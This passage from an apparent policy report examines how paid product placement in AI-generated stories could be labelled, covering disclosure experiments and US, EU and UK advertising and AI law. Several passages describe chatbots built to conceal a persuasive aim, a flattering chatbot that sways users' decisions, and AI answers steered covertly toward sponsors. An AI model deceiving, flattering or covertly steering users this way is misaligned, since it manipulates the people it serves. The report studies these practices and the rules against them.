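Clear labels may also make the publisher seem less credible. Readers who recognised the bank's article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, while those who did not rated it at 4.46. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers could not assign people to recognise an ad. But if recognition does cause the lower rating, publishers have a reason to choose labels that few people notice to protect their reputation.

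The same conflict arises on social media. In *Blending in or standing out?*, Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025) tracked the eyes of 152 people scrolling through an imitation Instagram feed. People tended to lose interest in an ad at once if they looked at its label early, but gave it about as much attention as a friend's post if they missed the label. Advertisers therefore gain most when a label is present but people overlook it.

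Many paid posts have no label. The European Commission and authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it (ICPEN, *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, many influencers used vague words such as "collaboration" (16%) or "partnership" (15%), and only 34% made the disclosure visible without a further click or scroll. The Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024) reported that authorities would investigate more than 300 of the influencers.

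An influencer has to remember to label each sponsored post, while a story app could add a label automatically whenever a sponsor pays. The app's operator could disclose or hide all its sponsorships with a single decision.

### Where people want a labelled ad

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a label changes the best place for an ad in an AI answer. They matched each of 258 conversations between users and a chatbot to an ad. The ads were typically 25 words long, and the answers about 194. They then put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Software adjusted the ad's wording to suit each place, but the answer stayed the same. The ads had a "Sponsored" marker in one set and no marker in the other.

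People compared two positions at a time and answered six questions, such as which version they preferred and in which the ad was easier to notice. The 18,576 judgments gave each position a score, and the four scores add up to 1. Leaving aside ties and the order in which people saw the versions, the scores predict the result of any comparison:

chance that people choose A over B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

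| Position of the ad | Preferred, no label | Preferred, with label | Easier to notice, no label | Easier to notice, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Early in the answer | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Without a label, people liked the ad best late in the answer but before the end, and they would choose that position over the end about 56% of the time. With a label, they preferred the ad at the end, by about 59% to 41%. An unlabelled ad can pass for part of the answer, but a label in the middle interrupts it. People also said they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad at the end, so that position suited both readers and advertisers.

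Without labels, these preferences give an incentive to hide ads. People liked the late position best, and they also found the ad hardest to notice there. When people had a clear view on both which ad was more noticeable and which version they preferred overall, they preferred the version with the more noticeable ad only about 30% of the time.

The experiment has several limits. The raters never compared a labelled answer with an unlabelled one, so their scores do not show whether they want labels. They also knew that every answer contained an ad. They were university students and researchers, and the paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 for each set in another.

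Ai and colleagues asked eight leading language models the same questions. When the two versions swapped places, the models contradicted themselves in 31% of cases on average. Nearly all of them favoured an ad at the end, whether or not it had a label. These results are a reason for caution about advertising methods, such as AdSteer, that researchers have tested mainly with a language model as the judge.

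### "Paid for" and "made by AI"

A label can disclose that somebody paid for the content or that a program wrote it. Either can be true without the other. Bulgari paid for a novel that a person wrote, and a chatbot can write a story that nobody has sponsored. The Harbour Coffee story would need both labels for full disclosure, but only the sponsorship label would help readers understand why the cup appears in it.

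In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared labeling a chatbot as AI with also showing people its instructions. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The bot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that goal. Some participants saw no notice, and some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design. Others saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

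| What people saw | Average shift towards the bot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

People noticed the AI label but learned nothing new from it. Of those who saw it, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, but at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Users of a story app would probably also learn nothing new from an AI label.

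People who saw the instructions raised more objections in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably more annoyed or angry. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured harsher penalties. This fits Eisend and colleagues' finding that understanding a message's purpose affects people's opinions more than recognising it as an ad does.

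The experiment could not separate the effects of the different parts of the notice. A plain notice that Harbour Coffee paid for a scene would probably have less effect than an alarming one saying that a bot has orders to hide its aim. The effect might also fade as people got used to such notices. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label left most of the chatbot's persuasive effect in place.

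Stronger warnings were less successful in another experiment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them and take their side. A basic AI label made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot a little, but did little to stop its advice from influencing them. People may find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that argues for somebody else's policy.

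There is little evidence on AI labels in advertising. Meguellati and colleagues found that people who recognised an ad as AI-made liked it less, but those people were guessing, not responding to a label. Experiments on stories have produced conflicting results about whether an AI label makes readers less absorbed. In *Seamless or Deceptive?*, Jing and Meng (2026) propose to test different levels of disclosure for products that AI adds to finished video, but they had no results when they published the plan.

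An AI label could therefore make a story app's readers less absorbed in its stories without telling them about the sponsor, so it would be a poor substitute for a label that discloses payment.

### Labelling the Harbour Coffee story

Most of this evidence comes from articles, television and chatbots, so applying it to a detective story takes some guesswork. The app could put a label before the story, in the sentence that mentions the cup, after the story, or in a list of sponsors elsewhere in the app.

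A notice before the story might read: "Advertising. Harbour Coffee paid to appear in this story and wants you to like its shops." This uses the word "advertising" and states the purpose while the reader can still ask for a different story. It would not make readers immune to persuasion, since Storm and Stoller's readers favoured the brands in the stories despite a warning. Explaining the practice more fully when people first open the app might also help. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman found that preparing readers in advance, which they call inoculation, made them more likely to recognise native advertising.

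The notice would also give away part of the plot. A reader who knows that Harbour Coffee has paid can guess that the barista is not the murderer, because a coffee company is unlikely to pay for that. The sponsor must also be chosen before the app shows the first line. If an auction chooses the sponsor while the model is writing, the app would have to hold back the story until it was complete or use a vague notice such as "may contain advertising". Readers would probably learn to ignore a notice that appeared on every story.

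A mark beside the brand's name, such as "Harbour Coffee (ad)", shows exactly what the company paid for. Readers would probably notice it, since many looked at a label in the middle of a news page. Research on timing suggests that they would also remember the brand better and think only a little less of it. But the mark does the most harm to the story, because it interrupts the scene just when the reader should be absorbed in it. A faint underline that reveals the sponsor when tapped would interrupt less, but few readers would tap it, just as few people clicked the label in the chatbot experiment by Tang and colleagues.

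Marking the sentence is also not enough if the payment affected other parts of the story. Qiu and Mei point out that once commercial influence enters the writing process, the line between ordinary text and advertising becomes harder to locate and disclose. If Harbour Coffee's instructions also made the barista kinder and the rain colder, a mark on one sentence would miss those changes.

A notice after the story doesn't give away the plot or break the reader's absorption. It can also cover the whole story, including influence that no single sentence shows. Advertisers would like it least, since late labels did the most damage to brands. Readers would learn of the payment only after the scene had influenced them, and anyone who stopped halfway would never find out. Readers might also forget the notice within a week but still find the brand name familiar.

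A list of sponsors doesn't interrupt the story, and it barely weakens the advertising because hardly any readers would open it. Journalists, researchers and regulators could check it against the app's stories. It could also record deals that no label in the text can mark, such as a payment from coffee producers for stories that show coffee in a good light.

The best of these designs for readers is probably a specific notice before the story and a reminder after it, with the list as a public record. Readers would be less absorbed in the story and sponsors would be less satisfied. A company that cared mainly about its sponsors would choose the list alone, or a tappable underline, and could still claim to disclose everything.

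The app could avoid most of these problems by leaving the story alone and putting a labelled Harbour Coffee ad below it, where people preferred labelled ads in chatbot answers. Readers might still dislike the ad. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, only two found ads in AI answers acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable. The researchers conclude that people will accept such ads only with clear disclosure, but the survey is too small to show how many would accept disclosed ads.

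Labels do very little to help children recognise advertising. In the pooled experiments, the correlation between a label and recognising an ad was 0.300 for adults but 0.019 for children and teenagers. Few experiments have tested children, and some kinds of label may work better than others. On present evidence, though, a label would not be enough to make paid product placement in an app's bedtime stories fair to a child, who may not be able to read the label.

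## What existing advertising law requires

In the United States, Harbour Coffee could probably pay for its cup to appear in a detective story without anyone telling the reader. European and British law would require disclosure more often, although legislators wrote much of it with newspapers and television in mind. The most detailed product placement rules cover television and video but not written fiction. No regulator seems to have applied any of these laws to a story that software wrote for one reader, so how they would apply to Harbour Coffee is partly a matter of interpretation.

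### Deceptive advertising in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and sometimes consumers, can enforce.

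The FTC first applied this test to disguised print advertising in 1967, when it objected to a newspaper column of restaurant write-ups that looked like independent reviews. The agency's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), adopted in December 2015, draws on that decision and many later ones. An ad is deceptive if its format leads people to think it comes from someone other than the advertiser, even if all its claims are true. A label generally has to appear with the message it qualifies, so a notice after a story would probably come too late.

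Under the statement, the FTC judges an ad aimed at a particular group by its effect on ordinary members of that group. The ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of them. A bedtime story app that contains ads would therefore need to label them in a way that children understand.

But a footnote in the statement makes an exception for product placement. If a company pays for its brand to appear in entertainment that makes no objective claim about the product, the FTC thinks the payment is unlikely to affect anyone's decisions. It reasons that people may believe a claim more readily if they think it is independent, but here there is no claim to believe. Under the FTC's staff guide, the video game with the branded sunglasses needs no disclosure, even though players may not realise that the sunglasses maker paid. A story in which a detective warms her hands on a Harbour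 Coffee cup is almost the same case.

The exception dates from a dispute with Commercial Alert, the group that later campaigned against *Cathy's Book*. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2004), the group asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, in 2003 to require pop-up messages identifying product placements as they occurred. FTC staff refused in February 2005 and said they would deal with deceptive placements case by case. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2005), observed that Commercial Alert objected to the mixing of entertainment and marketing, while the FTC was looking for misleading claims. Advertisers had good reason to welcome the refusal. The advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz doubted that AT&T's tie-in with *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* would have happened if the word "advertisement" had to appear whenever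 the host mentioned the company.

Small changes to the story could take Harbour Coffee outside the exception. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), a lawyers' guide, suggests that disclosure is probably necessary if a programme shows someone choosing the product over others or benefiting from it. The FTC's definition of a claim also includes statements about a whole category of products and criticism of a competitor's product. The table applies this guidance to different versions of the story.

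| What the story contains | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| The detective drinks a cup of Harbour Coffee | No disclosure necessary |
| The barista explains that Harbour Coffee has half the usual caffeine | Disclosure necessary, and the claim must be true |
| The detective passes two other cafés because Harbour Coffee is better | Disclosure probably necessary |
| A named rival's coffee makes the informant ill | Uncertain, because readers may not take a fictional poisoning as a claim about the real product |
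| Tapping the cup opens Harbour Coffee's own app | Disclosure necessary before the reader taps |
| The heroes drink coffee and the villains drink tea, with no brands | No disclosure necessary unless the story makes an objective claim about coffee |

The answer about tapping the cup comes from another of the FTC's game examples, in which a player who picks a branded bar of soap is taken to the soap maker's app. Qiu and Mei call this kind of influence "redirection", and American law covers it more easily than the other kinds. The law mostly does not cover framing, in which the story favours coffee without naming a brand.

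The exception assumes that there is little to disclose when a placement makes no claim, but the experiments on short fiction show that merely naming a brand can change preferences. Under the FTC's own test, information is also material if it affects whether people choose to interact with an ad in the first place, and a reader who knew about the payment might ask for another story or use another app. This weakens a defence the FTC could offer, that disclosure would make no difference because Storm and Stoller's readers favoured the brands in the stories even after a warning.

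The footnote compares a paid placement with one that a writer includes for creative reasons. That comparison fits poorly when an app picks a sponsor by auction and tailors the placement to what it knows about the reader. The exception is a statement of policy, so the FTC could narrow it for tailored placements without new legislation.

### Endorsements and chatbots that steer

The FTC's Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255) explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to endorsements. An endorsement is a promotional message that people are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, the connection must be clearly disclosed. Since a 2023 revision, the Guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be people,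 which could include a chatbot with a name and a personality.

A story character's praise for a product probably would not count as an endorsement under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Endorsement Guides. In one of the Guides' examples, two shoppers in a television commercial discuss how well a detergent works. The FTC does not treat this as an endorsement, because viewers can see that the scene is fictional. A detective in an AI-generated story could therefore praise her coffee without endorsing it, although any factual claim she made would still have to be true. If the reader stops the story to ask the app where to find good coffee, the answer would look like the app's own advice, and a paid recommendation would need a disclosure. A companion app is harder to classify, because its characters are invented but talk directly to the user about the user's life.

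In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the FTC's business blog, staff member Michael Atleson gave the agency's plainest advice about chatbots. He wrote that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a particular product because of a commercial relationship, and that generative AI output should clearly distinguish paid material from the rest. He was most concerned about harmful decisions in areas such as finance, health and housing. Such steering could be unfair as well as deceptive, but unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, so steering someone to a cup of coffee would be unlikely to qualify.

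Atleson's post is no longer current guidance. It dates from a four-year period whose business guidance blogs the FTC removed in March 2025, according to a Wired report cited by the news site Common Dreams. The removal matters less because the post was never binding and rested on older policy that the FTC had adopted formally. Under the 2015 statement, search engines must disclose paid results because people expect results in order of relevance. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot asked to recommend a café.

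In July 2026 the FTC returned to steering, this time proposing a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological purposes. Its central sentence, quoted by Reed Smith, covers companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. Taken literally, this would include steering for a sponsor. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), disclosure in the terms of service would not be enough under the proposal, and the further a system departs from users' expectations, the more visible the notice would have to be.

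The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal, and it would be of limited use against Harbour Coffee even if it had. The proposal depends on companies having promised accurate answers, and readers don't expect accuracy from a detective story. It would also create no new legal duties, since it only explains how the FTC intends to apply Section 5.

### Sponsorship rules for American broadcasters

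American broadcasters have a broader duty to disclose than advertisers have under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under 47 U.S.C. 317, a station that airs material in return for money or anything else of value must announce at the time that it was paid for and who paid. This duty applies whether or not the programme makes a claim about the product. An exception covers goods that a company supplies free or at a nominal charge for use in a programme, unless the programme identifies them more than their use reasonably requires.

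A companion law, 47 U.S.C. 508, covers payments the station may not know about. Anyone who pays a programme's producer or a station's employee to include something must report the payment, and so must the person who accepts it. Breaking this law is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A similar chain of reporting would suit generated stories, where a sponsor might pay an advertising network that supplies an app.

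The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 73.1212, requires only one sponsorship announcement during the programme. For commercial products, naming the company or product is enough if it is clear that the mention identifies a sponsor. A line in the closing credits can therefore meet the rule without revealing which scene the company bought. The broadcasting trade publication RBR reported in 2006 that this was part of Commercial Alert's complaint, since viewers could not learn who the sponsors were or which parts were ads. The FCC opened an inquiry into embedded advertising in 2008, but the inquiry led to no new rules.

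The same regulation waives the announcement for feature films made mainly for cinemas. If *The Bulgari Connection* had been a television drama, the station would have had to name Bulgari, but a cinema version shown later on the same station would have needed no announcement. Neither law covers the printed novel or a story app, because both apply to broadcasting. If a radio station read out the Harbour Coffee story and knew of the payment, it would have to identify the sponsor.

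### Television and paid editorial content in the European Union

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which EU countries put into effect through their own laws, has the most complete rules on product placement. Article 11 allows placement except in news and current affairs, consumer affairs, religious and children's programmes. The sponsor must not influence the content in a way that affects the provider's editorial independence, and the programme must not directly encourage people to buy the product or give it undue prominence. Viewers must be told about the placement at the start and end of the programme and after each advertising break, though countries may waive this for programmes that the provider neither made nor commissioned.

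These rules apply to moving images, so they do not cover a written detective story. They might not cover a video version either. The directive defines a programme as an item in a schedule or catalogue that a provider has established, and it covers services that address the general public. A film that software makes for one viewer fits neither description well. If the directive did apply, it would ban paid product placement in children's stories and cause problems for any app that let a sponsor's instructions shape the plot.

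The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies across media. Its first annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including, in point 11, a trader paying for editorial content in the media to promote a product without making this clear to the consumer. Authorities don't have to show that the hidden payment affected anyone's decision, whereas the FTC's treatment of product placement depends on whether it did.

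The payment need not be money either. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German magazine that had invited readers to a shopping evening at a fashion retailer. The retailer had supplied photographs for the article for free. The court held that the photographs could count as payment if they had a definite link with the published promotion. The whisky that Seagram gave Bill Fitzhugh would probably have met that test.

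Harbour Coffee could argue that point 11 does not apply because a story is not "editorial content in the media", a phrase that suggests newspapers and magazines, and because a cup in the background does not promote anything. It could also cite the directive's preamble, which leaves "legitimate product placement" unaffected but does not define it. The argument from the preamble would be stronger for a television drama that follows the placement rules than for a story app, which has no such rules to follow.

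It may also be hard to hold a publisher responsible under the directive. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled on a free German newspaper that had marked paid articles "sponsored by" instead of using the German word for advertisement, which regional press law required. The court held that the directive did not govern the publisher in that situation, so the regional law could stand. If the same reasoning applied to story apps, the directive would bind Harbour Coffee, but the app's duty would depend largely on national law and on whether it was acting on Harbour Coffee's behalf.

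Point 11a, which countries have had to apply since May 2022, bans search results that hide paid ads or paid rankings. It could apply to a chatbot asked to find a coffee machine, but it would seldom affect fiction, because a request for a detective story is not a search for products.

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an older and less discussed law, fits the story app better. Article 6 requires an online service to make its commercial communications clearly identifiable, along with the company it makes them for. These include any communication designed to promote a company's goods or image, directly or indirectly. A coffee cup that a brand paid to place in a story would seem to qualify, even if no character praises the coffee. But the article doesn't specify a label's wording or position, and its force depends on the national laws that implement it.

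### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act has more specific rules for advertising on online platforms. Article 26 requires a platform to label each ad as an ad in real time, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. Article 28 bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

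Much of this would suit the Harbour Coffee story, because the reader could learn that the company had paid and why the app had chosen her. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public, and a story that only one reader sees is not public. An app that kept its stories private would therefore probably not be a platform, though it might become one if it let readers publish them.

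Article 39 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable repository of the ads they have shown. The repository must include each ad's content, sponsor, dates, targeting criteria and audience size for a year after the ad last appeared. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because of failings in its repository. The rule is designed for ads with fixed content. Harbour Coffee's cup might appear in 50,000 differently worded scenes, and the act doesn't specify whether the app should publish all of them, a sample or only the sponsor's instructions.

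ChatGPT is now in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act. It became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 because more than 45 million people a month use it in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks the service creates. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that OpenAI must account for its advertising system in that assessment and publish an ad repository.

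How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is less clear. The designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million users, but the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate the two, and they argue that the chat could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. A detective story that ChatGPT wrote without searching would be a borderline case. Articles 26 and 28 apply to online platforms, which the act treats as a separate category from search engines, so the designation does not automatically make ChatGPT subject to those duties.

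### Three sets of British rules

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, allows product placement in films, series, sport and light entertainment but not in news or children's programmes. When a programme they made or commissioned contains product placement, channels must show a "P" symbol at its start and end and after each advertising break. British-made programmes cannot take payment to feature alcohol, gambling or food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar, among other products. A British television drama could not have accepted Fitzhugh's whisky deal, and Harbour Coffee might get its black coffee on screen but not a very sugary iced coffee. Ofcom's placement rules don't apply to novels or written stories in an app.

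The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 would be more likely to cover the app. Its consumer provisions, which took effect in April 2025, keep the ban on paid editorial content that hides the payment. They also let the Competition and Markets Authority decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the authority had to go to court. Like the European ban, the UK ban leaves open whether a story counts as editorial content in the media.

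The advertising industry's own code requires ads to be obviously identifiable. It covers paid editorial content only if the sponsor also has some control over that content. The code might not have covered Bulgari's arrangement with Fay Weldon, since she insisted on complete freedom. It would probably cover content from a model instructed to show Harbour Coffee "in a positive light". The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, cannot fine anyone, but it can order an advertiser to withdraw or change an ad, publicise a refusal to comply and refer the case to consumer authorities.

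### What regulators have done about hidden advertising

Regulators have repeatedly acted against hidden advertising, but usually against paid opinions or news and seldom against product placement in fiction. The table lists some of the main cases.

| Case | What audiences did not know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG, 2005 | The record company had given radio stations money and gifts to play its songs | $10 million settlement with New York's attorney general |
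| ADT, 2014 | Experts who reviewed a home security system on television and radio worked for its maker | FTC order to disclose, no fine |
| Mondelez, 2014 | YouTube presenters' Oreo-licking contests were ads, which British viewers could not tell before they clicked | The Advertising Standards Authority barred the videos in that form |
| Machinima, 2015 | The company had paid people who praised the Xbox One in gaming videos | FTC order to disclose, no fine |
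| Warner Bros., 2016 | The company had paid popular YouTube channels to promote a video game | FTC order to disclose, no fine |
| Sinclair, 2020 | A cancer institute had paid for items that looked like local television news | $48 million settlement with the FCC, which also covered unrelated matters |

The American cases over online videos show that first penalties are usually weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks a resulting order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court. Harbour Coffee and the app would risk little more than bad publicity and an order to label future stories. Gaming publishers were also slow to change. PC Gamer's *FTC's new disclosure guidelines for influencers leaves no room for misunderstanding* describes a group of YouTubers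 who promoted the game *Dead Realm* in 2015 without disclosing that they had helped to develop it.

Labeling an ad does not always protect the advertiser. In 2011 the FTC sued a marketer whose weight-loss ads imitated news reports, even though some of the sites were labeled "Advertorial" in small print at the top. In an earlier case about a fake magazine review, the FTC listed the glossy paper, torn edge and page numbers as parts of the deception. It might apply similar reasoning to an app that imitated a well-known author's style to sell a product, since it considers the overall impression an ad gives.

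The closest case involving fiction comes from Germany. In 2005 the journalist Volker Lilienthal revealed that companies and trade groups had for years paid to put products and themes into *Marienhof*, a soap opera on public television. German broadcasting law now prohibits paid themes as well as hidden brands, so it also covers paid framing. Like the placement rules, this ban applies to broadcasting and would not clearly cover a written story.

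European authorities can sometimes act without evidence of a contract. In a 2011 case about a Greek television programme that had shown a dentist's cosmetic treatment, the Court of Justice held that payment is strong evidence of intentional hidden advertising but that a regulator can establish the intention in other ways. That approach would help with generated stories, because nobody can tell from the text whether anyone paid.

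### Paid speech inside fiction

The US First Amendment limits what regulators could do about paid brands in stories. Commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a sale, has less protection than fiction. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may freely ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it must show a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest and that the rule is no broader than necessary.

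In *Bolger* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a condom maker's pamphlets on preventing disease were commercial speech. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product and the company had an economic motive for distributing them. No single factor was enough, but the combination was. The Harbour Coffee story names a product and somebody profits from it, but it isn't in the form of an advertisement, and publishers also profit from ordinary novels. A court would therefore probably treat most of the story as fully protected. The FTC's 2015 statement covers only commercial speech, so an FTC action could fail before the court considered whether the story was deceptive.

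It is harder to say how the law should treat one paid sentence in a protected story. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charity. It held that when commercial and fully protected speech are "inextricably intertwined", the whole has full protection. A sponsor could argue that a paid scene in a café is inseparable from its story and so has full protection too.

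A regulator would have a good answer in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), which concerned a company that sold Tupperware and gave home economics advice at parties in student rooms. The court held that the sales talk and the advice were separable because nothing required the company to combine them. Similarly, a detective story doesn't need its café to be a Harbour Coffee, and PILA can add or remove a brand after the text is complete. *Riley* also left room for a short disclosure, since the court noted that a state could still require fundraisers to reveal that they were professionals.

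In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court applied an easier test to rules that make advertisers state plain, uncontroversial facts to prevent deception than to other rules that require speech. "Harbour Coffee paid to appear in this story" is such a fact. But the easier test was designed for advertising, and a publisher could argue that it should not apply to a label on a novel. Popeo and Price (2004), of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours less regulation, argued that compulsory labels on television placements would violate free speech even if the placements were shown to do harm. The FTC refused Commercial Alert's petition on other grounds, so the argument was not tested in court.

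A ban on paid brands in fiction would be very difficult to defend in an American court, but a rule requiring a brief disclosure of payment would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Requiring a warning that the story is manipulative would be riskier because that description is open to dispute.

Courts have also not settled whether text from a language model counts as speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the point. Even if a model has no speech rights, the company that instructs it and the person who reads the story may have them.

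In response to the FTC's proposal on steering, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the agency that judging which AI outputs are accurate would violate the First Amendment, and that the proposed disclaimers would make the violation worse. This objection is much weaker against a sponsorship label, because an official only has to establish whether someone paid for the placement. Politics may restrain the FTC as much as the Constitution does. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978, and how Congress reduced its powers after a newspaper mocked it as a "national nanny".

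### Who answers for a sentence that a model wrote

Suppose Harbour Coffee pays for a simple mention, and the model adds that doctors recommend its coffee for headaches. The placement would have been exempt, but it now includes a health claim that nobody at the company wrote or approved. The company could still be liable, because Section 5 does not require intent. Under the Endorsement Guides, advertisers can be responsible for misleading statements by the people they pay, and the FTC expects them to give those people guidance and monitor what they say. A sponsor that cannot read every story would need software to check them, or a placement narrow enough that the model has little room to invent claims.

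The app would risk liability too. The FTC's staff guide puts responsibility on everyone who directly or indirectly helps create or present a native ad, and the FTC has taken action against advertising agencies and affiliate networks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided, but not for content that the service helped create. It therefore looks like a weak defence for an app that chose the sponsor, wrote the instructions and generated the sentence.

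In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case concerned an error about the airline's own product and does not bind courts in other countries, but it suggests that companies that blame their software are unlikely to get much sympathy.

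A company that only supplies the model is less directly involved in the sale. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce detailed customer reviews with invented facts. The agency argued that Rytr gave others the means to deceive, but it set aside its order in December 2025. An American model supplier with no part in the sponsorship therefore seems unlikely to face FTC action over a customer's hidden ads. A supplier that ran the ad auction or wrote the advertising software would have a weaker defence.

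Most of these duties do not apply if no deal exists, as when a model picks up Harbour Coffee's name from an altered web article. The company that planted the mention may have broken the law, but an investigator would have to find the evidence in its records.

Where there is a deal, a generated story may leave better evidence than a printed one. A novelist and a sponsor may make their arrangement in conversation, but an app's operator has to give the model written instructions. If the operator kept an instruction to mention a brand subtly and favourably, investigators could use it as evidence of intent. Intent matters because the FTC presumes that a claim is material if the advertiser intended to make it, and that consumers are reasonable to understand an ad as the advertiser meant them to.

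## New rules for AI and proposals for embedded ads

Since 2025, several governments have written rules specifically for AI. Most require companies to disclose that software produced a text, picture or video, but very few require them to disclose who paid for it. A European reader of the Harbour Coffee story should now learn that a program wrote it, but the AI rules alone would not require anyone to tell her that a coffee company paid for the café scene. Most ideas for dealing with the payment are still proposals.

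### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

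A brand name in a story is probably not subliminal. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes subliminal stimuli as too brief or subtle for people to notice, and a reader can see the words "Harbour Coffee" even if she later forgets them. A hidden instruction to praise the brand and conceal the payment looks more like deception. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system is likely to stay within "lawful persuasion" if it operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. An app that hid its sponsor would have trouble showing that it was transparent.

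The ban would still not apply, because a cup of coffee does too little harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration and cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. A betting company could be at more risk of breaching the ban if it paid for nightly stories in which the hero wins back his losses, and the app showed them to a reader who had mentioned his debts. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

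### Telling people that AI wrote it

The AI Act's transparency duties are in Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The first duty is to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. A single request and reply counts as an interaction, so the duty covers story apps. An exception applies when the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission interprets it narrowly and does not allow it where children or other vulnerable people may use the system and find it less obvious. One prominent notice before the first story would usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions would not, and apps for children may need to repeat the notice.

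The second duty is to mark generated content in a form that software can read, and to make a tool available that detects the mark. This covers fiction, and also software that alters human writing, unless the change is standard editing, such as correcting grammar. If a program rewrote a scene in a finished novel so that the characters met at Harbour Coffee, the result would probably need the mark. Replacing one lipstick brand with another, a change made by hand in *Cathy's Book*, would be a less clear case, because the answer depends on whether the change affects the text's meaning, style or intent.

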